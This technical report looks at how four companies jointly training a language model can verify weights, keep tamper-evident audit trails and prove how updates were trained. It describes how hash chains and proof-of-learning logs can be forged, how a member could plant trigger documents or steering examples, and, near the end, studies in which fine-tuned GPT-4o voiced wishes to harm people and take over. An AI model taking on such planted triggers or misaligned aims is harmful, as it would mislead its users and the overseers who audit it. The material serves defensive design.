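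Most of these measures address theft, but the members also need to prevent substitution. Anthropic's work on "inference verification" comes closer to meeting that need. Its roadmap of 19 October 2026 describes a prototype, running on its live service, that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic has so far described the check only as an internal tool, but if outsiders could use such a check, B, C and D could confirm that A was serving checkpoint 41.

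### Hardware and private copies

With trusted execution environments, the members have to trust the hardware maker instead of A. If the maker designs the chip badly or loses control of its signing keys, an attestation may be worthless. The members also have to trust the approved program, because an attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of mistakes.

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on protected server processors. These attacks require hands-on access to the machine, which rules out most remote intruders but not A, if A houses the machines. The members could put the machines in a data centre that none of them owns, with cameras and a rule that nobody enters alone. They could also split the key service across processors from different makers, so that an attacker who breaks one design does not get the key.

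These access controls do not restrict a readable copy that a member already has. After receiving a readable copy of checkpoint 41, member B can train away the model's refusals and run the result privately, even though the official service will not load it. The members could prevent this by sending B only encrypted weights and releasing the key only to an approved training program inside a trusted execution environment.

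Encrypting every copy of the model so that it can be unlocked only with the other members' agreement would weaken a member's right to leave, because its checkpoint would be useless if the others refused. For a model with modest capabilities, the members may reasonably accept unencrypted copies and rely on the contract. If the model could help someone carry out a serious attack, they have a stronger case for keeping every copy locked and using a custodian for departing members.

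## What should the audit trail record, and how is tampering detected?

Suppose that in September a customer complains that the shared model overlooked a payment deadline in a contract. The access controls should have kept unapproved weights out of service, but the members still have to establish which checkpoint and system prompt produced the answer, what had changed since the previous version, who approved the change, which test results the approvers saw, and whether they waived any requirement. Some of this information is in A's deployment software and some is in B's training logs, while the reasons for a waiver may exist only in an email from D.

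An audit trail records these facts in one place, in time order, and makes later alterations detectable. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe that tools for tracking experiments log settings and scores in detail but often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and why. They propose storing those decisions as separate entries next to the technical events they concern.

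### What goes into the record

Adapted to B's contract update, their framework would produce entries like these.

| Stage | Type of entry | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Dataset registered | Version 3 of B's contracts, with origin, licence and hash |
| Training | Fine-tuning started, checkpoint saved | Starting checkpoint, code version, settings and seed |
| Testing | Evaluation | Scores and the version of each test |
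| Decision | Approval, waiver or attestation | Who decided, why, and for which file |
| Service | Deployment completed, configuration changed | Date, share of users, system prompt and filters |
| Operation | Filter triggered, incident opened or resolved | The complaint and the members' response |

Software can write most of these entries, but people have to record decisions, including approvals and waivers. A waiver allows an exception to a normal requirement for a limited time or purpose. Under the framework, each decision entry lists the person responsible, the reason, the items covered, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

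An ordinary approval process can easily fail to record a waiver. Suppose the members release checkpoint 41 before B has finished testing it on German contracts, on condition that only British customers use it until 30 June. If the trail records only the approval, an investigator who notices the missing test cannot tell whether the members agreed to release without it or overlooked it.

The proposed system has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters inside the training and serving software write an entry whenever something relevant happens. The store layer keeps the entries in a file or database that accepts additions but no changes. The use layer lets auditors check the record for tampering, extract every entry about one model, and compare two releases.

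All entries share the same fields: an event number, the time, the system and person involved, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, two hashes and an optional signature. An industry or a consortium can add stricter rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment, in what Ojewale and colleagues call a profile. The four members would also want a field for the organisation behind each entry and, because the shared fields include only one model identifier, fields for the parents of a merged model.

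B may not want its rivals to read its training log. It can keep the log private and put a signed pointer in the shared trail. The pointer contains the private entry's address and a few harmless details, such as the model version and the hash of the weights file. C can then see that an entry exists and which file it concerns. An auditor with B's permission can follow the pointer and read the rest.

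Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that their design is practical. It attaches to a common training program with a few lines of code, records requests to a running model, and prompts people for the details of approvals and waivers. It also checks the finished log and reports the first inconsistent entry. The library shows that these parts can work together in ordinary development software, but it implements only some of the design. They report no measurements of speed or storage, and no trial with auditors, several organisations or a frontier model. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports tests of overhead and tamper detection for a similar ledger, but that ledger was built for document analysis and data processing, not joint training.

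### A chain of three entries

The hashes that identify checkpoints can also protect a log. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its contents and the previous entry's hash, so a change to an early entry changes the hash of every later one.

A toy version of the hash multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses a fixed value of 1. Suppose B's model found 88 per cent of the payment terms, just short of the required 90, and three members approved the merge without noticing.

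| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| B registers version 3 of its data | 3 | 7 × 1 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| B's model scores 88 per cent | 88 | 7 × 10 + 88 = 158 | 58 |
| Three members approve the merge | 3 | 7 × 58 + 3 = 409 | 09 |

After the customer's complaint, someone at B changes 88 to 92. An auditor repeats the calculation for the second entry and gets 7 × 10 + 92 = 162, which ends in 62, but the log has 58. If they also change 58 to 62, the third entry no longer matches, because 7 × 62 + 3 = 437, which ends in 37, and the log has 09.

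Anyone could cheat this toy example by finding another number that produces the same two digits. The Python library uses SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit results. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

### Getting round the chain

Someone who controls the entire log can change the score and recalculate every later hash. The new chain, ending in 37, is as consistent as the old one. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain without the third. An auditor can detect this deletion only by knowing the chain's original length or last hash from another source, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain reveals whether anyone has truncated it.

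A could also maintain two valid chains, showing B one that includes an approval and C one that does not. An event that nobody records leaves no gap in the chain, so checking the chain won't reveal that the event is missing.

If each member signs its own entries with its private key, A cannot rewrite C's approval. Numbering each member's entries also helps, because a jump from C's 17th entry to its 19th reveals that one is missing. But A can still remove C's most recent entry, and C can replace its own old entries with newly signed ones.

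An outside time stamp makes it harder to alter old entries undetected. Each evening, A sends the latest hash, but not the entries, to an independent service, which signs the hash together with the date. If someone rewrites June's entries in September, the new chain has a different final hash and no stamp from June. A could still have prepared two chains in June and obtained stamps for both.

The members can catch that by comparing their copies of the log. Each can keep a complete copy, since 10,000 entries a month at one kilobyte each come to about 10 megabytes. If B's copy has the hash 09 at the third entry and C's has 37, they have seen different histories. A weekly comparison may be all the four members need to protect themselves from one another. It gives less assurance to a regulator or an injured customer, because all four could agree to rewrite the record.

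### Public logs and witnesses

A transparency log is a record that outsiders can check. Its operator accepts signed statements, adds them to the end of a list and publishes a signed summary of the whole list. To make the summary, the operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is among a million, since 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million entries to one hash. A similar proof shows that today's list contains yesterday's unchanged, with any new entries at the end.

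*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in June, defines a general standard for such services. Birkholz and colleagues compare the process to notarisation in the final draft. The service checks that a statement meets its registration policy, records it, and issues a receipt. The standard is for statements with a single issuer, so A, B and C would each register a separate approval of a merge.

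Receipts can help prevent events from going unrecorded. If the serving system requires a receipt as well as three valid signatures, A cannot put a checkpoint into service without leaving an entry. This check does not cover a secret training run on B's own machines, and a receipt does not prove that the recorded test score was true.

The log's operator might show different lists to different people. Independent witnesses guard against this by following the log, checking that each new summary extends the last one they saw, and signing it. Suppose there are five witnesses, and users accept a summary only if at least three witnesses have signed it. Summaries of two conflicting lists would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If users accepted two signatures, the operator could show one list to two witnesses and another list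 to two others, and deceive users even if every witness were honest.

The software that counts these signatures also has to work correctly. *CVE-2026-49834*, a 2026 notice from Croatia's cybersecurity response team (CERT.hr), described a flaw in a widely available verification library. When a user required confirmation from several logs, the library could count one log several times, so an attacker needed to compromise only one. The developers have fixed the flaw.

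That library belongs to Sigstore, an open-source signing project that runs a public log called Rekor. The log prevents someone from making a signature and then hiding it, as NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains. Sigstore had intended to make a redesigned version, Rekor v2, the default, but is keeping the original for the foreseeable future and offering v2 as an option. Rekor v2 requires changes to users' software, and the coming move to signatures that resist quantum computers will require more. A consortium that expects to need its records in ten years should therefore save the receipts, public keys and verification software along with the entries.

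### Tracing a merged model to its parents

A merged model has several predecessors, whereas each version in an ordinary version history has only one. For example, the members might create checkpoint 42 by averaging new updates from B and C and adding the result to checkpoint 41.

| File | Made from |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint 42 | Checkpoint 41, B's second update and C's first update, with equal weight |
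| B's second update | Checkpoint 41 and version 4 of B's contracts |
| C's first update | Checkpoint 41 and version 1 of C's insurance claims |
| Checkpoint 41 | Checkpoint 40 and B's first update |
| B's first update | Checkpoint 40 and version 3 of B's contracts |

Each row should also point to the approval, the tests and the merge program. Members can then follow the links in either direction. Tracing back from checkpoint 42, they find two versions of B's contracts and one set of C's claims. If C later discovers it had no right to use those claims, members can trace the claims forwards to checkpoint 42, every later checkpoint and every registered derivative. D's private derivative appears only if D has recorded which checkpoint it started from.

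Existing tools can represent such a network. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on responsible development, describes systems that link datasets, processing steps, models and human decisions in medicine and other safety-critical fields. Auditors can query the links to find a dataset's origin, inspect how it was anonymised, or locate an approval.

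This kind of tracing usually stops at the dataset. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that existing systems either give detailed histories that nobody can verify, or protect their logs from tampering but leave out what happened to individual examples. The members could therefore prove that a claim was in C's dataset but not know whether the training program ever used it.

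### Signed models and build records

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A program calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect missing files as well as altered ones.

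Some large publishers use the signing format. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also reports adding the format to Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data. Checking the signatures is less well established. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers download models, found that operators still have to enforce signature checks manually at download. An operator who forgets the check gets no benefit from the signature.

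A signed folder also doesn't show how its contents were made, but a build record does. *Sentry* (2025) describes in-toto, an open framework for such records, in which a statement lists one or more files with their hashes and contains a claim about them. The issuer signs the statement and can enter it in a transparency log. SLSA, a related framework for software security, specifies claims about how a file was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), these claims identify the system that built the file, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything it used. For B's update, the record would name the training cluster, the script, the seed, checkpoint 40 and the dataset.

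Few publishers of compressed models provide enough detail for anyone to repeat the compression. People who run open models on their own computers often use a compressed copy, with perhaps 4 bits per weight, usually made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature does not cover that copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of the 198 that met their criteria recorded the full software environment used to make the files, partly because the file format has no field for it.

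Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four collections of Qwen models. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried. After they added two missing details, about how the processor rounds numbers and the precision used in different parts of the model, seven of eight compressed files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The main obstacle was therefore missing records. These models were small enough to run locally, but a consortium that compresses a frontier model to serve it more cheaply would face the same problem. It should record the compression settings so that C can repeat the work and compare hashes. Signing the compressed file would not be enough, because a dishonest supplier can sign a file it has tampered with.

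### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. Software companies use these lists to find out, for example, which of their products include a component with a newly discovered flaw. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements that an AI system's bill of materials should include. They cover seven areas, including the system as a whole, its datasets and its security. They supplement the elements for ordinary software, and none is mandatory.

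Several of the list's elements suit a jointly trained model. The list allows more than one producer and gives companies involved in fine-tuning as an example. The elements include the model's hash, the earlier model it came from, its known derivatives, and the source and licence of each dataset. The document's author signs it. But no element records who approved a release or which requirements they waived, so the document can accompany a checkpoint but cannot replace the audit trail.

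Common formats also exist. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) extended SPDX, an international standard for software, to cover datasets and training. They checked the result through interviews with practitioners and an industrial case study.

The information needed to fill in these documents is often missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 public models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. Their average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Only 39 per cent named any dataset, 17 per cent mentioned technical limitations, and 10 per cent included an assessment of safety risks. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description.

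Some of these gaps may come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which seems unlikely given how often publishers write one. The study also measures what a tool can extract from public pages, not how many developers issue bills of materials themselves. Still, the study shows why a consortium should collect the information as the work happens. Erfan and colleagues mention two research systems. AIBoMGen generates and signs the bill of materials during training, and Atlas records a model's history using trusted execution environments and a transparency log.

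### Secrecy and deletion

A complete trail would be valuable to a competitor or a thief because, even without the contracts, it could reveal when B trains, how much data it has, which tests its models fail, and which machines hold the weights. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording descriptions of events rather than raw text, keeping sensitive details in separate logs with tighter access, and logging each time someone inspects the evidence. Users of their library are responsible for confidentiality.

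Hashing a secret does not always hide it. If B publishes the hash of a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, C can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. B can prevent this by appending a long random number to the score before hashing it. To prove the score to an auditor later, B reveals both the score and the random number.

Audit records may contain personal data, such as a customer's conversation in a complaint or an employee's name in an approval. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have such data erased, whereas the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. Deleting an entry from the middle of a hash chain would break it. The members can instead keep the conversation in ordinary storage and put only its hash, calculated with a random number, in the chain. When the customer asks for deletion,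 they erase the conversation and the random number, and the chain still verifies. A regulator may not accept that the remaining hash is always anonymous, so the members should take legal advice before adopting this method. They should keep names and conversations out of public logs, since nobody can remove an entry there.

B might misuse a deletion rule to destroy the report of its model's 88 per cent score. To discourage that, the trail should record who deleted what and on which legal ground, and someone outside B should approve the deletion. Once the members open an incident, they should suspend routine deletion of related material unless the law requires the deletion.

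The members could delete routine conversations after a few months, but keep hashes, test results and approvals for as long as anyone uses a checkpoint or derivative that depends on them, and then until the deadline for legal claims has passed. They also need a plan for private logs, because if B goes bankrupt or leaves on bad terms, its signed pointers may lead to records that no longer exist. B could deposit an encrypted copy with an outside auditor and divide the key among the members, so that any three of them can open it during an investigation without B's help.

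## Can a member prove how an update was trained?

According to the audit trail, B trained its update from checkpoint 40 on version 3 of its contracts, using the script on file. B signed that entry, and the hash chain shows that nobody has altered it since. But B trained on its own machines and could have signed the same entry after doing something different.

The entry makes several claims, and each could be false on its own.

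| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| B used the registered contracts | B skipped half of them to save computing time |
| B used nothing else | B added 300 examples that steer users towards its own contract templates |
| B followed the declared procedure | B trained for twice as many steps |
| The contracts were lawful to use and accurate | B took some from a client without permission, and others have the wrong payment terms marked |

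Evidence for one claim may not help verify another. An auditor could find clear traces of B's contracts in the update and still miss the 300 extra examples. Researchers have developed several ways to check what data a trainer used and how it trained, but have tested them only on models well below the frontier, with at most 13 billion weights.

### Repeating part of the training

The most direct check is to train the model again and compare the results. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) turns this into a procedure. During training, B regularly saves the weights and records which examples it used between saves, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. An auditor later loads one saved copy, trains it on the listed examples and compares the result with B's next copy. The interval passes if the difference is smaller than an agreed tolerance.

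Repeating every interval would take about as much computation as the original training, so the auditor checks a random sample. Suppose B saved enough copies to divide its run into 100 intervals, and the auditor repeats 10. If B cheated in 20 intervals, the auditor has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one. If B cheated in only one, the chance is 10 per cent.

A replay tests whether B used the registered data and nothing else, and whether it followed the procedure, during the intervals the replay covers. B could also cheat before the log begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, warns that a developer could train on a private dataset first and on the trust's data afterwards. The four members can rule this out by requiring B's log to start from checkpoint 40, whose hash they all have.

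The tolerance is harder to defend because the auditor starts each interval from B's own saved copy, so small deviations can add up unnoticed. If the auditor allows B to be off by 0.01 in each of 100 intervals, B's final weights could be off by as much as 1. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on the method. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites it as evidence that a dishonest trainer can forge a log by exploiting the errors that the auditor has to tolerate.

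In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for traces of the data in the saved copies instead. A model's error on an example tends to fall just after it trains on that example, then partly rises again. If the error on one of B's contracts dips at the point where B claims to have trained on it, that supports the claim. They also had the trainer commit to its random seed in advance, which makes it harder to try many seeds and submit the luckiest result. They reported that their checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

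This test is good at showing that B used the registered contracts, but it often can't show that B used nothing else, because the contracts leave the same dips whether or not B mixed in other material. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) compared methods and found that the test often missed added data. Srivastava and colleagues also note that the test works only for supervised learning, in which the model learns from fixed examples with known answers, and that models may not always overfit in this way.

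### Why honest reruns differ

An auditor needs a tolerance because an honest rerun often doesn't produce exactly the same weights, even with the same data, seed and software. Computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the rounding.

A computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different types of graphics processor divide the same sum among their circuits differently, so they add the numbers in different orders. Over thousands of training steps, the small rounding differences lead to different models.

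Srivastava and colleagues had both trainer and auditor calculate with extra digits, then round after each layer of the model. This removes most differences, but not when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, B's chip may get 2.501, which rounds to 3, while the auditor's gets 2.499, which rounds to 2. B therefore records that it rounded up, and the auditor does the same. B records a direction only when its result is close to a boundary. If B recorded a direction every time, the auditor might copy "down" from B's result of 3.001 when its own is 2.999, and get 2 instead of 3.

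With this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical weights when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the rounding log needed about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step, but nobody could tell beforehand which log entries would be needed.

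Exact reruns also let B and the auditor settle a dispute by rerunning only a small part of the training. Each hashes their saved copies, and they compare the hashes. If the two final copies differ, they compare the middle ones. If those match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. They keep halving the range until they find one interval where their copies match at the start and differ at the end. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 intervals. An expert panel can then rerun that interval to see who is right, which also protects B from a false accusation.

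B could still pick rounding directions that suit it, but only among models that result from the approved data and procedure. A bigger obstacle is that the method was not designed for training spread across many machines, which any large model requires. The members can reduce the problem by giving the auditor the same type of chip that B used, since Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of chip without any log. The auditor must see B's data and weights whether or not the chips match.

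### Checking updates as they happen

B can run checking software alongside its training program instead of saving large checkpoints for a later audit. In Liu and Sharma's system, this software records a hash of the examples in every training step and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The fingerprint taken after each step must match the one taken before the next, so B cannot easily change the weights between steps. The software also picks some steps at random and repeats them immediately.

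The system slowed training by at most 19 per cent on a model with 2 billion weights when it repeated 1 per cent of the steps. It almost always detected added or omitted data once the amount was large enough for an effective attack. B can keep its data private, but anyone checking whether B used a particular document needs a copy of that document.

These tests spread the altered data evenly over the run. The chance of detection depends on how many steps B alters, since the software has a 1 per cent chance of repeating each one. With 500 altered steps, the chance that the software repeats at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. With five, it is only about 5 per cent, so an attacker who packs the extra examples into a few steps might escape detection. Repeating 10 per cent of the steps would raise the chance for five altered steps to about 41 per cent, but would require more computation.

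B also controls the machine that runs the checking software. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program that signs the records, and they assume that the trainer cannot imitate or modify it. The scrambling may be enough to discourage cheating on the research leaderboard they also built, but rival companies have more to gain from defeating it, so the consortium would be safer running the signing program in protected hardware.

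### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets B show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Nobody has to repeat the training or see the contracts.

Such proofs rely on checks that are much cheaper than the calculation itself. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose B multiplies two small tables and gets one number wrong:

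| First table | Second table | B's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 51 | 43, 50 |

After B has fixed its result, the auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3. In each row of B's result, the auditor multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 3, then adds them, which gives 85 and 196. Doing the same to the second table gives 23 and 31. The auditor then multiplies the first table by 23 and 31, which gives 1 × 23 + 2 × 31 = 85 and 3 × 23 + 4 × 31 = 193. B's result is wrong because it gave 196 instead of 193.

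The check saves no work on such small tables, but for two 4,096 by 4,096 tables it needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. B could pass with a wrong result only if it guessed the auditor's numbers.

Here the auditor can read the tables. In a zero-knowledge proof, B first makes a commitment to them, a short code that hides their contents and prevents B from changing them later. B's answers to random challenges then reveal only whether the calculation was correct. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that real systems use a more elaborate version of this check for multiplication and, for other operations, prove that each input-output pair appears in a table of valid pairs.

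A proof of one training step shows that B started from certain locked weights, took its examples from a locked dataset, calculated the adjustment correctly and arrived at the next weights. A chain of such proofs can connect checkpoint 40 to B's update. The chain shows which procedure B followed and that it used only data from the locked dataset, but B could have put its 300 extra examples in that dataset before locking it.

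*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the verifier needs to know the training algorithm, which is often a trade secret. This is a minor drawback for a consortium that already approves training scripts.

### How large a model can the proofs handle?

Early proofs covered very small models. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, which made it more practical to combine proofs across many training steps, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). They tested it on a 10-million-weight version of VGG-11, an image network. Proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), or 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues.

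Researchers have since extended such proofs to much larger models by covering only the training of low-rank adapters, which leaves the base weights unchanged. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to open-weight language models with up to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues, who include one of the *zkLoRA* researchers, report that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre chip for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a 2,000-step update would take almost six days on one chip, though B could split the work among several.

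Most of the difficulty comes from converting training into a form that can be proved. AI chips are fast because they work with short, imprecise numbers, whereas many proof systems need exact whole numbers up to 256 bits long. The proof must also cover every intermediate result. For one training step on a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the job fits on one chip only because the software processes one layer at a time.

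*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove a step and under 200 milliseconds to verify the final proof. Its design also attaches a source and licence to each example and can prove that B respected limits, such as using at most 5 per cent medical examples.

Those timings should be treated with caution because the preprint doesn't name the base model or give its size, so readers can't tell whether the system is faster than zkLoRA or was only proving a smaller model. Its reference list also misnames Kaizen's developers. The proposal to include licences and limits in the proof is useful whether or not the timings are accurate.

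No training proof in Xia and colleagues' November 2026 review covers a model with more than 13 billion weights. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued for verifying training at frontier scale in their June 2026 preprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but the largest reported training proofs still cover far smaller models.

Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving each step by proving how the finished model performs. B commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and B proves its score without revealing the weights. Because B cannot change the weights after seeing the questions, it can't tune the model to them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but the researchers measured those operations separately, so a complete proof would take longer.

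Such a proof supports none of the claims in B's audit entry. It is also unnecessary when B hands over its update, since C can run the tests itself. It would help if B wanted to show that a private derivative still met the consortium's behavioural limits without giving rivals the file.

### Training in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can identify the program that ran inside it. For training, that program would hash the starting checkpoint, dataset, settings and finished update, and add the hashes to the chip's signed statement. The members could then compare the statement with B's approval.

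If the other members have reviewed the program and know that it reads only the listed dataset, the statement supports B's claims about the data and the procedure. The contracts stay hidden from them. As with a zero-knowledge proof, someone still needs to inspect the dataset behind the hash, because the chip cannot check whether the contracts were obtained lawfully.

Protected hardware adds far less computing overhead than a zero-knowledge proof, although the clearest recent measurements are for answering users' requests rather than training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a performance loss of about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on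 NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) recorded delays 21 to 30 per cent longer on one older H100 chip for two language models, the larger with 30 billion weights.

Training a large model could slow down more because its many chips constantly exchange intermediate results, which the system must encrypt. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) identified transfers between processors as the bottleneck, but it used a simulated system and much smaller models such as GPT-2. Asad and Grunseid likewise found that the slowdown grows with the share of time that chips spend on encrypted exchanges. The members should therefore measure the slowdown in their own training program before they set a budget.

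Protected hardware has the same weaknesses here as in the serving system, except that B now owns the machines. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one chip can defeat the whole scheme by signing a statement about training that never took place. A neutral data centre would keep B away from the chips, but B might object to sending its contracts there, even encrypted.

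### Which method should the consortium use?

In this table, "data and procedure" means that a method can support B's claims that it used the registered data, used nothing else and followed the declared procedure.

| Method | What it can prove | What stays secret | Cost | Largest model tested | What the members must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun with rounding logs | Data and procedure | Nothing from the auditor | Trainer 1.2–1.4 times normal time, auditor 1.3–1.7 times | 117 million weights | At least one honest auditor |
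| Test for temporary overfitting | B used the registered data | Little from the auditor, who needs the data and saved weights | Low | About 100 million, in a later comparison | Models briefly overfit to each example |
| Checks during training | Data and procedure, if B altered enough steps | B's data and method | Up to 1.19 times normal time | 2 billion | B cannot break the signing program |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | Data and procedure, for the locked dataset | Data and weights | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion, adapters only | The cryptography and the proof software |
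| Protected hardware | Data and procedure, for the hashed dataset | Data and weights | 1–40 per cent when answering requests; training may differ | 30 billion when answering requests | The chip maker, the program and physical security |

The choice depends mainly on who may see B's contracts. If B accepts an independent auditor, a rerun on the same type of chip is simple and gives strong evidence. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original training, so the members may be able to rerun important updates in full and spot-check the rest. B must keep the data long enough for the audit, which may conflict with a duty to delete personal information.

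If nobody outside B may see the contracts, protected hardware is the most practical option for a large model. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting a chip maker, but at present they suit small adapters on modest models. The members could also train in protected hardware and let an auditor repeat a few randomly chosen steps. B would then have to defeat both checks to cheat, and the auditor would see only a small part of the data.

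With any of these methods, the evidence should end with the hash of the file that the members vote on. Otherwise B could prove that it trained one update properly and then submit a different one. The members should also settle the seed before training starts, because otherwise B could try many seeds in secret and report only the best result. A, C and D could each contribute a random number after B has locked its data, and B could combine the three into the seed.

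### Was the data lawful and accurate?

No calculation on the weights can show that B had permission to use a contract. A licence label inside a zero-knowledge proof shows only that B used an example with that label, and B may have written the label. Likewise, if someone marked a 30-day payment term as 60 days, the proof would confirm that B ran the training correctly but would not detect the error.

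Cryptography can still help an auditor check hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request a calculation on the hidden data or weights. For example, C could use such a system to check whether B's dataset includes any of C's insurance claims. *ZKPROV* (2025) has the narrower aim of tying a model to its claimed dataset without proving every step of the training.

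Someone has to read documents to check permission and accuracy. An outside reviewer could take a random sample of 200 contracts, check B's rights to them and compare the marked payment terms with the originals. If none of the 200 has an error, the reviewer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of all the contracts do. But if 300 planted examples were hidden among 100,000 contracts, a sample of 200 would miss all of them more than half the time. The reviewer should therefore also search the full set for unusual groups of documents, such as many that praise B's templates.

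The reviewer then calculates and signs the dataset's hash. If B's training proof contains the same hash, the members know that B trained on the dataset the reviewer inspected. Even if B trains honestly on sound data, the update can be harmful, so the members also have to test it.

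## How can members detect a harmful update?

A harmful update can be an honest mistake, the result of carelessness, or deliberate. B might train on accurate contracts and accidentally weaken the model's refusals. It might buy a collection of legal answers without noticing that many are wrong. Or one of its employees might plant documents that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Tests on the model rarely show which happened, because a planted document has the same effect whether B wrote it or unknowingly bought it. To establish intent, the members have to look at the audit trail and question the people involved.

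### Narrow training, broad damage

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a frontier model of 2024, on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes replied to questions unrelated to programming by saying it wanted to harm people and take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Its frequency depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of about 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards as interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

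The same thing can happen with bad legal advice, which is closer to B's work. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including law, health and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so the errors a data reviewer is most likely to miss may also be the most harmful.

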